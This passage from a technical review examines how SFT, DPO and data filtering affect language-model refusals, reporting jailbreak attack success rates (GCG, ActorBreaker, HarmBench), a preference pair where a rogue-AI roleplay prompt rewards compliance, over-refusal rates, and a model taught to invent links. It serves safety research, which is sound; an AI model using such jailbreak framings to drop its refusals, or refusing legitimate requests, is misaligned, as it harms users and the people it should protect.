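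The second attempt is the most informative. Each training pair contrasted a good refusal with a harmful answer that the model itself had written. By the end of training, the model favoured the refusal in nearly every pair, but it refused none of 16 new harmful prompts. The third attempt used about 28,400 pairs made by other researchers and also failed.

The training log for the second attempt shows how both results can be true. The average value of β log(*p*_θ/*p*₀) for the refusals reached 0.85. Since β was 0.1, a typical refusal had become about *e*^8.5, or 4,900, times as probable as before. But if the original model would have written that refusal once in a billion tries, the trained model would still write it only once in about 200,000. DPO rewarded this relative gain even though the harmful answer was still the most probable, and therefore the one a user would see. SFT on refusals avoids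 this problem because its loss stays high until the refusal itself is probable.

A larger dataset or more forceful training might have succeeded, and Manacá is small, with 1.7 billion parameters. But Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, had the same difficulty with Llama 3.1 8B. Changing 5% of its preference pairs was not enough to teach it artificial habits, such as working the word "goblin" into its answers. They also had to put the habit into about 5% of the SFT answers. The alternative was more aggressive DPO, which damaged the model's general ability. Preference training seems much better at strengthening a behaviour the model already shows than at introducing a new one.

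### A dedicated round of safety SFT

The Manacá researchers restored refusals by adding another round of SFT. The final mix had 1,539 refusals, 280 examples of helping with legitimate requests, some of them sensitive, and 1,700 general examples. After this training, the model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts that it had not seen. A phrase matcher counted the other six responses as failures, but the researchers read them and found that four were refusals in unexpected words and only one was a real failure. The model also refused 9.2% of 184 legitimate requests.

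Any loss of general ability was small or uncertain. The model's conversation score rose slightly, from 2.54 to 2.67 out of 10, but its score for following precise instructions fell from 27.8% to 22.2%.

Training on about 1,500 refusals after general SFT on 291,223 examples turned a model that complied with nearly everything into one that refused nearly everything harmful. This is the best direct support for adding safety later. The researchers did not try mixing the same examples into the first round of SFT, so the result doesn't show that a separate round is better than keeping safety data in the main corpus.

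The balance of the mix mattered a lot. In an earlier version, only 10.6% of the examples were general, and the model refused half of the legitimate test requests. The researchers then held the refusals and helpful examples fixed and varied the share of general data from 10% to 60%.

| General data in the mix | Harmful prompts refused (of 16) | Legitimate requests refused (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 11 |
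| 40% | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | 14 | 2 |
| 60% | 15 | 4 |

With 20% and 30% general data, the model also refused all 16 harmful prompts. The researchers recommend about 40%, but the safety figures are too imprecise to justify that specific a choice. Each figure comes from 16 test prompts and one training run, and all the variation in safety comes from two prompts. The fall in false refusals from 11 to 2 is nearly three standard errors, which is large enough to take seriously, but the rise from 2 to 4 could easily be chance.

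Preference training may be more useful after the model has learned to refuse. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that adding DPO after SFT in Hausa cut false refusals to 11%, while the models still refused every harmful test prompt. SFT had made the refusals more fluent, but DPO did not reward the models for maintaining that fluency. The paper concludes that the models learned how to refuse from SFT and when to refuse from DPO. Neuwinger and colleagues' preference training also reduced false refusals.

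### Losing refusals after SFT

Later training unrelated to safety can also make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, fine-tuned versions of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 100,000 examples that included refusals. They then ran DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, which mainly reward helpfulness. In the version whose pretraining had ended with ordinary web text, the refusal rate fell by an average of 32.2 percentage points across three sets of harmful prompts. Reinforcement learning on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers lowered the same version's refusal rate by 16.9 points.

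Another version had seen 500 million tokens of text about harmful requests and safety at the end of pretraining. After SFT it refused no more often than the web-text version, but it lost only 24.0 points under DPO and 6.1 under reinforcement learning. Two models can therefore look equally safe after SFT and lose very different amounts of safety later. However, this version also refused more harmless prompts, and a classifier found little difference in how harmful the two models' answers were. The protection also nearly vanished when the researchers added the safety text to a model that had already trained on four trillion tokens. The loss of refusals under ordinary preference training matters more for data cleaning, because it can happen even when the SFT corpus was well made.

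### Preference pairs that punish refusing

Part of such a loss can come from the preference data. Bhalla and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire studied Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs used for Olmo 3. DPO on these pairs raised Olmo 3 7B's average accuracy on general tests from 54.1% to 62.9%, but also made the model comply with more harmful requests.

Part of the problem was traced to preference pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused. In an example from Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the prompt describes a fictional world without ethics and asks the model to play a rogue AI and find a dealer in an unnamed substance. Training on this pair with the DPO loss directly lowers the probability of refusing.

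To find similar pairs, the researchers computed a refusal direction, the average difference between the SFT model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They scored every answer by how strongly its activations pointed in that direction, then ranked the pairs by how much higher the rejected answer scored than the preferred one. Deleting the top 5%, about 13,000 pairs in Dolci, removed many of the pairs that train a model not to refuse.

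They also tried keeping every pair and adding a term to the loss, a method called reward shaping:

$$L(\theta) = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta_\theta + \lambda(s^+ - s^-)\big)$$

Here βΔ stands for the expression inside σ in the DPO loss, *s*⁺ and *s*⁻ are the standardised refusal scores of the preferred and rejected answers, and λ is negative. For example, suppose λ is −2 and the rejected answer scores 1.5 higher. The added term is then +3, which lowers the loss, so the pair has only about a tenth of its usual influence at the start of training. If the preferred answer scores 1.5 higher, the added term is −3 and the pair has nearly twice its usual influence. Reward shaping can therefore strengthen refusals beyond what the original data would teach, while deletion alone is less suited to this.

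The table shows the average share of harmful answers on a set of safety tests that includes jailbreaks. The Tülu model used its own preference dataset, and the others used Dolci.

| Model | After SFT | After ordinary DPO | After DPO without 5% of pairs | After DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
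| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |

The regression was small for Olmo 3 7B and much larger for the 32B model. Deleting 5% of the pairs more than reversed it in both models and kept nearly all of the gain in general ability. With those pairs deleted, Olmo 3 7B scored 63.3% on the general tests. The 32B model scored 68.8%, compared with 58.8% before DPO and 69.8% after ordinary DPO. No run tested deleting 5% of the pairs at random, but a random deletion that small would be unlikely to halve the rate of harmful answers.

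Ordinary DPO also helped by making the models answer more harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. Olmo 3 7B answered 89.6% of them after SFT and 98.0% after ordinary DPO. The rate was 93.2% with the 5% of pairs deleted, but only 80.4% with reward shaping. Deletion therefore gave the better balance for this model, even though reward shaping produced fewer harmful answers.

Refusals were unusually easy to repair, as in Rosser and Lee's experiments with SFT data. Bhalla and colleagues also found that DPO taught a Llama model to invent web links when asked about sensitive subjects. The number of invented links in 100 answers rose from 37 to 412. Deleting 9,732 pairs whose preferred answers contained links lowered the number only to 354.

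Ai2, which develops Olmo, described the same regression in its own account of Goodfire's work, published in September 2026. *Where do LLM values come from* found a similar pattern by testing which values Olmo 3 7B favoured after each stage of training. During SFT for ordinary chat, the model moved towards values associated with refusing. It moved away from them during DPO and hardly moved during the final reinforcement learning. Goodfire's *Probe Based Data Attribution* reports that an earlier model, OLMo 2 7B, also started complying after DPO with some harmful requests it had refused after SFT.

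### What adding safety later requires

Removing copied refusals during cleaning may do little lasting harm to safety if the developer then trains on a dedicated set of safety examples, balanced with harmless ones. This worked for Manacá, and for the filtered Tulu2Mix corpus after WildTeaming added purpose-made data. There is no comparable evidence for deleting refusals and going straight to general preference training.

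Manacá's safety training came last, so no later stage could undo it. If preference training or reinforcement learning follows, the developer needs to screen out preference pairs that reward compliance with harmful requests. The developer also needs to test the finished model on both harmful and harmless prompts, even if it scored well straight after supervised fine-tuning.

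## How ordinary training examples weaken refusals

Fine-tuning a safe model on ordinary, harmless examples can weaken its refusals, even if nobody has removed refusals from the data. If a model is less safe after training on a cleaned corpus, the cause could therefore be either the refusals the filter removed or the examples it kept.

### What harmless data does to a safe model

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that training on ordinary examples weakened refusals in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. He, Xia and Henderson (2024) showed in *What is in Your Safe Data?* that some harmless examples weaken refusals far more than others.

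In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on harmless data, producing 138 fine-tuned versions. In 84 of these, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

How much training weakened refusals depended heavily on the type of data. Llama 3.1 8B originally complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. After light training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, Dolly or Code-Alpaca, which contain general or coding instructions, it complied with 34–59%. After the same amount of training on grade-school maths or medical exam questions, it complied with 0.3–1.4%. The other models mostly followed this pattern, although the maths data weakened refusals in OLMo 2 13B.

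Other researchers got worse results with the same maths dataset, GSM8K. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In He and colleagues' experiments, 100 random GSM8K problems raised attack success on the chat version of Llama 2 7B from 0% to 41%. Training settings probably explain part of the disagreement, since Qi and colleagues found that larger learning rates and smaller batches generally did more harm. Chance also matters, since compliance differed by up to 26 points between runs when Cao and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset three times. So calling a dataset safe or unsafe makes little sense without saying how it was used.

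After fine-tuning, the models' activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell the two apart using each original model's activations, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the classifiers separated the two groups as well as before, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, the activations for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless ones, and they had moved further in models that refused less. The experiment doesn't show that this shift causes the compliance, and the separation at the last token of the request was less complete for prompts from unfamiliar sources.

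An earlier experiment by He and colleagues is consistent with a change near the start of the answer. They rewrote the answers in 100 random Alpaca examples as lists. Training on the lists instead of the originals raised the attack success rate from 13.0% to 55.5%. Both versions had the same 100 requests, and the researchers had already used keywords to delete refusals from Alpaca, so only the form of the answers can explain the difference. They suggest that such data may teach the model to begin with something like "1. The first step is" instead of an apology.

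### Comparing an example's gradient with that of unsafe answers

If some ordinary examples cause most of the damage, a developer could try to remove them. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues tried this on the whole Tulu 3 SFT corpus in *Follow the Gradient* (October 2026), looking for examples that change a model in the same way as training on unsafe answers would.

Their method uses the gradient of an example's loss, a list of numbers showing how quickly the loss rises as each of the model's parameters increases. A training step on an example *z* moves the parameters a small distance against its gradient. If η is the size of the step and *u* is an unsafe answer together with its prompt, the step changes the loss on *u* to approximately

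$$\ell(u;\theta_{\text{new}}) \approx \ell(u;\theta) - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\ell(u;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta\ell(z;\theta)$$

If the product of the two gradients is positive, training on *z* also lowers the loss on the unsafe answer and makes that answer more probable. For example, suppose a model has two parameters and the unsafe answer's gradient is (2, 1). An example with gradient (1, 1) gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, so a step of size 0.01 lowers the loss on the unsafe answer by about 0.03. An example with gradient (−1, 0) gives −2, so a step of the same size raises the loss by about 0.02. The calculation doesn't use the example's subject, so a maths problem could score higher than a discussion of crime. The product is a simpler version of the influence functions that Luo and colleagues used, without the matrix *H*.

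Real gradients have hundreds of millions of entries or more, so Reddy and colleagues compressed them. They ran each Tulu 3 example through a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, and computed gradients only for its last four blocks of layers. They used random projection to shrink each layer's gradient to a 32-by-32 grid, then approximated the grid with two lists of 32 numbers, *a* and *b*. This reduced 1,024 numbers per layer to 64. The similarity of a training example *z* and an unsafe answer *u* is then

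$$s(z,u)=\sum_{\ell}\,(a_\ell^{z}\cdot a_\ell^{u})\,(b_\ell^{z}\cdot b_\ell^{u})$$

where the sum runs over the layers.

They did the same for 43,469 unsafe answers and their prompts from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. They grouped these answers into clusters with similar gradients and scored each Tulu 3 example by its average similarity to the members of the nearest cluster. They then deleted the highest-scoring 20% of Tulu 3 examples, about 188,000, and called the rest SafeTulu. Computing the Tulu 3 gradients took about an hour on eight H100 processors.

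Before using the method on Tulu 3, they tested it on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions after training. In a Mistral model already trained on such code, an insecure example scored higher than a secure one 86.5% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The figure was only 60.4% for a Qwen model also trained on insecure code, and close to or below 50% for both models before that training. This test gives little reason to expect that gradients can identify damaging examples before a model trains on them. The evidence for the method comes from the results of training models on SafeTulu.

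### Attack success and ability after training on SafeTulu

Reddy and colleagues fine-tuned four models on the full corpus, on SafeTulu and on three other versions with 20% of the examples removed. For the first of these three, they removed examples at random as a control. For the second, Qwen 3 8B rated every prompt and answer for safety from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), and the researchers removed the highest-scoring examples. For the third, they used He and colleagues' older gradient method, which also compares examples with safe answers.

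They tested the models with two attacks, GCG and ActorBreaker, on harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. The table gives GCG's success rate as a percentage, with the standard error over three training runs.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.67 ± 0.67 | 38.00 ± 1.53 | 48.33 ± 0.33 | 11.7 ± 0.3 |
| 20% removed at random | 52.00 ± 2.08 | 40.00 ± 0.58 | 48.00 ± 1.00 | 9.7 ± 0.7 |
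| 20% removed by the model judge | 47.33 ± 1.20 | 39.00 ± 1.58 | 46.33 ± 2.33 | 8.7 ± 0.7 |
| 20% removed by the older gradient method | 46.33 ± 2.60 | 35.33 ± 2.03 | 49.00 ± 1.15 | 9.3 ± 0.7 |
| SafeTulu | 37.00 ± 1.53 | 30.33 ± 0.33 | 41.33 ± 2.40 | 7.0 ± 0.6 |

SafeTulu gave the lowest attack success rate for every model. For Qwen, the rate was 10.7 points lower than with the full corpus and 15 points lower than with random removal. ActorBreaker's success rate also fell for every model, but only by 3 to 7 points compared with the full corpus. For Qwen, it fell from 43.0% to 36.3%, and the full-corpus figure had a standard error of 4.4 points.

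The results for Llama 3.1 8B show why the random control is needed. The success rate of attacks on the model fell by 4.7 points with SafeTulu, but it also fell by 2.0 points when the researchers removed examples at random. Only the other 2.7 points can be credited to the choice of examples.

The next table shows how ability and false refusals changed between the full corpus and SafeTulu. Higher is better on every test except OR-Bench, which measures false refusals.

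| Test | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (exam questions) | 19.8 ± 2.5 → 22.4 ± 0.7 | 15.3 ± 0.1 → 15.8 ± 0.3 | 14.4 ± 0.4 → 13.6 ± 0.6 | 29.3 ± 1.3 → 31.6 ± 1.4 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 37.2 ± 7.4 → 46.1 ± 1.4 | 43.8 ± 0.7 → 43.4 ± 0.5 | 38.0 ± 1.1 → 38.0 ± 0.2 | 66.9 ± 0.6 → 66.1 ± 1.0 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 52.6 ± 8.2 → 58.1 ± 0.4 | 33.4 ± 0.7 → 32.6 ± 2.3 | 35.2 ± 0.5 → 36.7 ± 1.3 | 68.5 ± 0.5 → 67.5 ± 0.4 |
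| MATH 500 (harder maths) | 26.3 ± 4.3 → 32.7 ± 0.5 | 14.3 ± 0.7 → 14.7 ± 1.1 | 9.9 ± 0.5 → 9.1 ± 0.1 | 40.0 ± 0.5 → 41.7 ± 0.6 |
| MBPP (programming) | 37.8 ± 1.7 → 40.2 ± 0.8 | 24.9 ± 0.4 → 25.6 ± 0.8 | 12.7 ± 1.0 → 12.7 ± 0.6 | 55.3 ± 0.8 → 55.2 ± 0.5 |
| MedQA (medical questions) | 24.1 ± 2.6 → 27.1 ± 0.5 | 19.3 ± 0.5 → 19.8 ± 0.6 | 22.6 ± 0.2 → 23.0 ± 0.1 | 45.1 ± 0.3 → 45.9 ± 0.5 |
| OR-Bench (false refusals) | 65.3 ± 5.8 → 65.1 ± 3.0 | 70.9 ± 2.8 → 67.1 ± 1.5 | 49.5 ± 1.5 → 51.1 ± 1.0 | 68.6 ± 2.4 → 66.5 ± 1.3 |

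SafeTulu seems to raise Qwen's average over the six ability tests a lot, from 33.0 to 37.8, but random removal raised it almost as much, to 36.5, and Qwen's three runs on the full corpus varied widely. The other models' averages changed by half a point or less. SafeTulu therefore did little or no harm to these models' ability.

Training on SafeTulu may have made the models slightly more cautious in general. Three of the four refused more harmless prompts on OR-Bench after training on SafeTulu than after training on data with examples removed at random, by about 3 to 5 points. A little of the extra safety may come from this general caution.

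The evidence has other limits. Three of the models have fewer than two billion parameters, and the largest has eight billion. Both attacks use the same set of harmful requests, and the standard errors reflect only randomness in training, so they don't measure how much the results would change with other requests. The filter removes examples that resemble unsafe answers, and the safety tests count unsafe answers. This isn't circular, because SafeRLHF and JailbreakBench are separate datasets, but it doesn't show that other kinds of safety, such as avoiding hostile language, would improve as well. Reddy and colleagues give no scores for the models before fine-tuning, so although SafeTulu is better than Tulu 3 on these tests, we can't tell whether either corpus made the models less safe.

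### What random removal and the judge imply for cleaning

Removing a fifth of Tulu 3 at random changed attack success by between −2.0 and +4.3 points, so cleaning that has nothing to do with refusals may do little harm to a corpus like this one. About 89,000 of the roughly 111,000 prompts in Tulu 3's safety datasets would remain, which is far more than most models seem to need. Cleaning may do more harm if the corpus has only a few hundred refusals, or if the filter targets them, as in the Tulu2Mix ablation. The random runs also suggest that a change of three or four points after cleaning is too small to attribute to the filter unless the experiment includes a random-removal control.

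The judge's results look like bad news for filters that read the text, since they are close to those for the full corpus. But at the 20% level, most of the judge's deletions were probably random. It gave whole-number scores, and the researchers broke ties by random draw. It removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of seven very different parts of Tulu 3, including maths, code, science and tables. Such even rates are what one would expect if nearly all of these examples scored 0 and the filter had to delete some of them to reach its quota. If *f* is the share of the corpus that scored above 0, then

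$$\frac{0.20-f}{1-f}\approx 0.155$$

which gives an *f* of about 5%. On this estimate, nearly three-quarters of the examples that the judge "chose" were a random sample of those it considered safe.

Smaller cuts give a fairer comparison. Reddy and colleagues varied the share removed for Llama 3.2 1B and measured the success of GCG.

| Share of Tulu 3 removed | Model judge | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|
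| 0% | 38.00 ± 1.53 | 38.00 ± 1.53 |
| 5% | 36.33 ± 1.86 | 35.00 ± 1.53 |
| 10% | 35.00 ± 1.53 | 33.67 ± 1.20 |
| 20% | 39.00 ± 1.58 | 30.33 ± 0.33 |
| 40% | 43.00 ± 2.52 | 39.00 ± 0.58 |

At the 5% and 10% cutoffs, the two methods are too close to tell apart. The gradient method does better at 20%, apparently because it can still rank examples that the judge rates as safe. At 40% its benefit is gone, perhaps because it has begun to delete examples that support safety. Developers therefore can't assume that a stricter filter is safer. The 20% cutoff may also look better than it is, because it was the best of the five on the same test that the researchers used to evaluate SafeTulu.

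### Failed tool calls and direct answers

Reddy and colleagues looked for features that were more common among the removed examples than among the rest. In a set of maths problems solved with Python, examples in which the code crashed were 1.71 times as likely to be removed as the average example. The filter removed 7.9% of that set, so it removed about 13.5% of the examples with crashes. Requests to write a simple Python function were 1.74 times as likely to be removed as other examples in their set, while problems that involved calculus were about half as likely.

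The researchers suggest that direct answers may strengthen a general habit of complying immediately. One removed example is just a greeting and an offer of help. The filter also tended to remove word problems solved by plain arithmetic and keep those solved with algebra. One exception is a coding dataset in which the filter was more likely to remove long-winded advice about software architecture than answers containing code that runs. The researchers call these patterns suggestive, and they did not retrain a model after removing only the failed tool calls or only the direct answers.

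A quality filter would probably catch some of these examples. A script can search for Python error messages, and a minimum length would remove the greeting. But a short, correct answer to a sum is good data by most standards, so the filter would probably keep it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe!* that quality scorers removed many openly harmful examples but kept some harmless-looking ones that still weakened safety.

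The gradient filter also removed many examples meant to teach safety. It deleted 39% of WildJailbreak and 41% of WildGuardMix, the two large safety datasets in Tulu 3, compared with 20% of the whole corpus. A refusal and an unsafe answer may have similar gradients because they respond to similar requests. But both datasets also contain harmless requests with helpful answers, and Reddy and colleagues don't report how many of the deleted examples were refusals. In the one pair of WildJailbreak refusals they print, the filter deleted a flat apology and kept a refusal that offered a lawful alternative.

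Attack success still fell, so these models evidently didn't need all of Tulu 3's safety data, much as Habibi and colleagues' model didn't need all of its refusals.

### Filtering by compliance with DataShield

Another recent filter uses the model's activations instead of gradients, much as Goodfire did to rank preference pairs. For Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, published in June, the starting point was 100 harmful requests, each with a compliant answer and a refusal. They took the average activations for the compliant answers and subtracted the average for the refusals, which gave a compliance direction *v*. An example with training answer *y*′ then gets the score

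$$\text{score} = (h(y') - h(y))\cdot v$$

where *h* is the average activation over an answer and *y* is the answer that the model would have given before fine-tuning. To save time, they estimated *h*(*y*) from the last token of the prompt. A high score means that the training answer is more compliant than the model's own, so training on it should make the model more compliant.

Researchers took 10,000 random examples from Alpaca or Dolly, removed the 20% with the highest scores, and fine-tuned three chat models on the rest. The table shows attack success on HarmBench.

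| Chat model | Before fine-tuning | All 10,000 Alpaca examples | Alpaca without the riskiest 20% | All 10,000 Dolly examples | Dolly without the riskiest 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 47.5% | 14.5% | 80.0% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.5% | 21.5% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.5% | 51.5% | 12.5% | 83.5% | 48.0% |

With Alpaca, the filter undid almost 90% of the damage in all three models, though Llama 3 had much less damage to undo. With Dolly, it undid about 60% in Llama 3.1 but only 28% in Llama 3, which still fulfilled more than half of the harmful requests. Scores on two other safety tests also improved in every case, with similar differences between models. The figures for Qwen trained on all the Dolly examples may be wrong, because *DataShield* gives the same three numbers for another filter's results on Llama 3, and one of the entries is probably a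 copying error.

These runs have no error bars and no control that removed examples at random, and removing a fifth of the data also shortened the training. The other filters partly make up for the missing control because they removed just as many examples. With one of them, GradSafe, attack success on Llama 3.1 was still about 44% after Alpaca training, so a smaller dataset can't account for a fall to 14.5%.

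In a separate experiment that included random selection, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 on 1,000 Dolly examples at a time. Attack success on HarmBench was 86.5% after training on the highest-scoring examples, 20.0% with random ones and 0% with the lowest-scoring ones, compared with 3.5% for the original model. The choice of harmless examples can evidently make a very large difference to attack success when the training data contains no safety examples.

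The risky Dolly examples were mostly open-ended questions with long answers, while the low-risk ones asked the model to classify something or find a fact in a passage. Reddy and colleagues' filter often removed short, direct answers, and He and colleagues' method picked out lists and maths. The studies used different data and models, so these findings may all be right, but they don't give a simple rule for a cleaning script. Not all the risky examples were entirely innocent either. One explains how to fake a fever to skip school, and a person reading the data might well have removed it.

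### Missing refusals and remaining examples

Including refusals in the data offsets only part of the effect of ordinary examples. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, with and without safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset. The share of harmful answers rose from 5.5% before fine-tuning to 31.8% after training on Alpaca alone. It was 21.8% with 250 safety examples, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000, so it is unclear whether more would have brought it back to 5.5%.

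Filtering and adding refusals can also work together. In *SEAL*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a selector to keep the 80% of a corpus most compatible with safe behaviour. Fine-tuning on this subset worked better than using a random selection or the full corpus. Adding safety examples equal to about 3% of the selected data could make the models even safer.

When a company fine-tunes a safe chat model on its own harmless data, that data usually contains few refusals, so any drop in safety comes largely from the examples it trains on. Missing refusals can matter more when training a base model. Both Tulu2Mix models were trained on the same ordinary examples, so those examples alone can't explain why one was so much less safe than the other, but they may have made the loss of refusals more damaging. To test this, researchers would have to train a base model on data with and without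 refusals, then repeat both runs after removing the riskiest ordinary examples.
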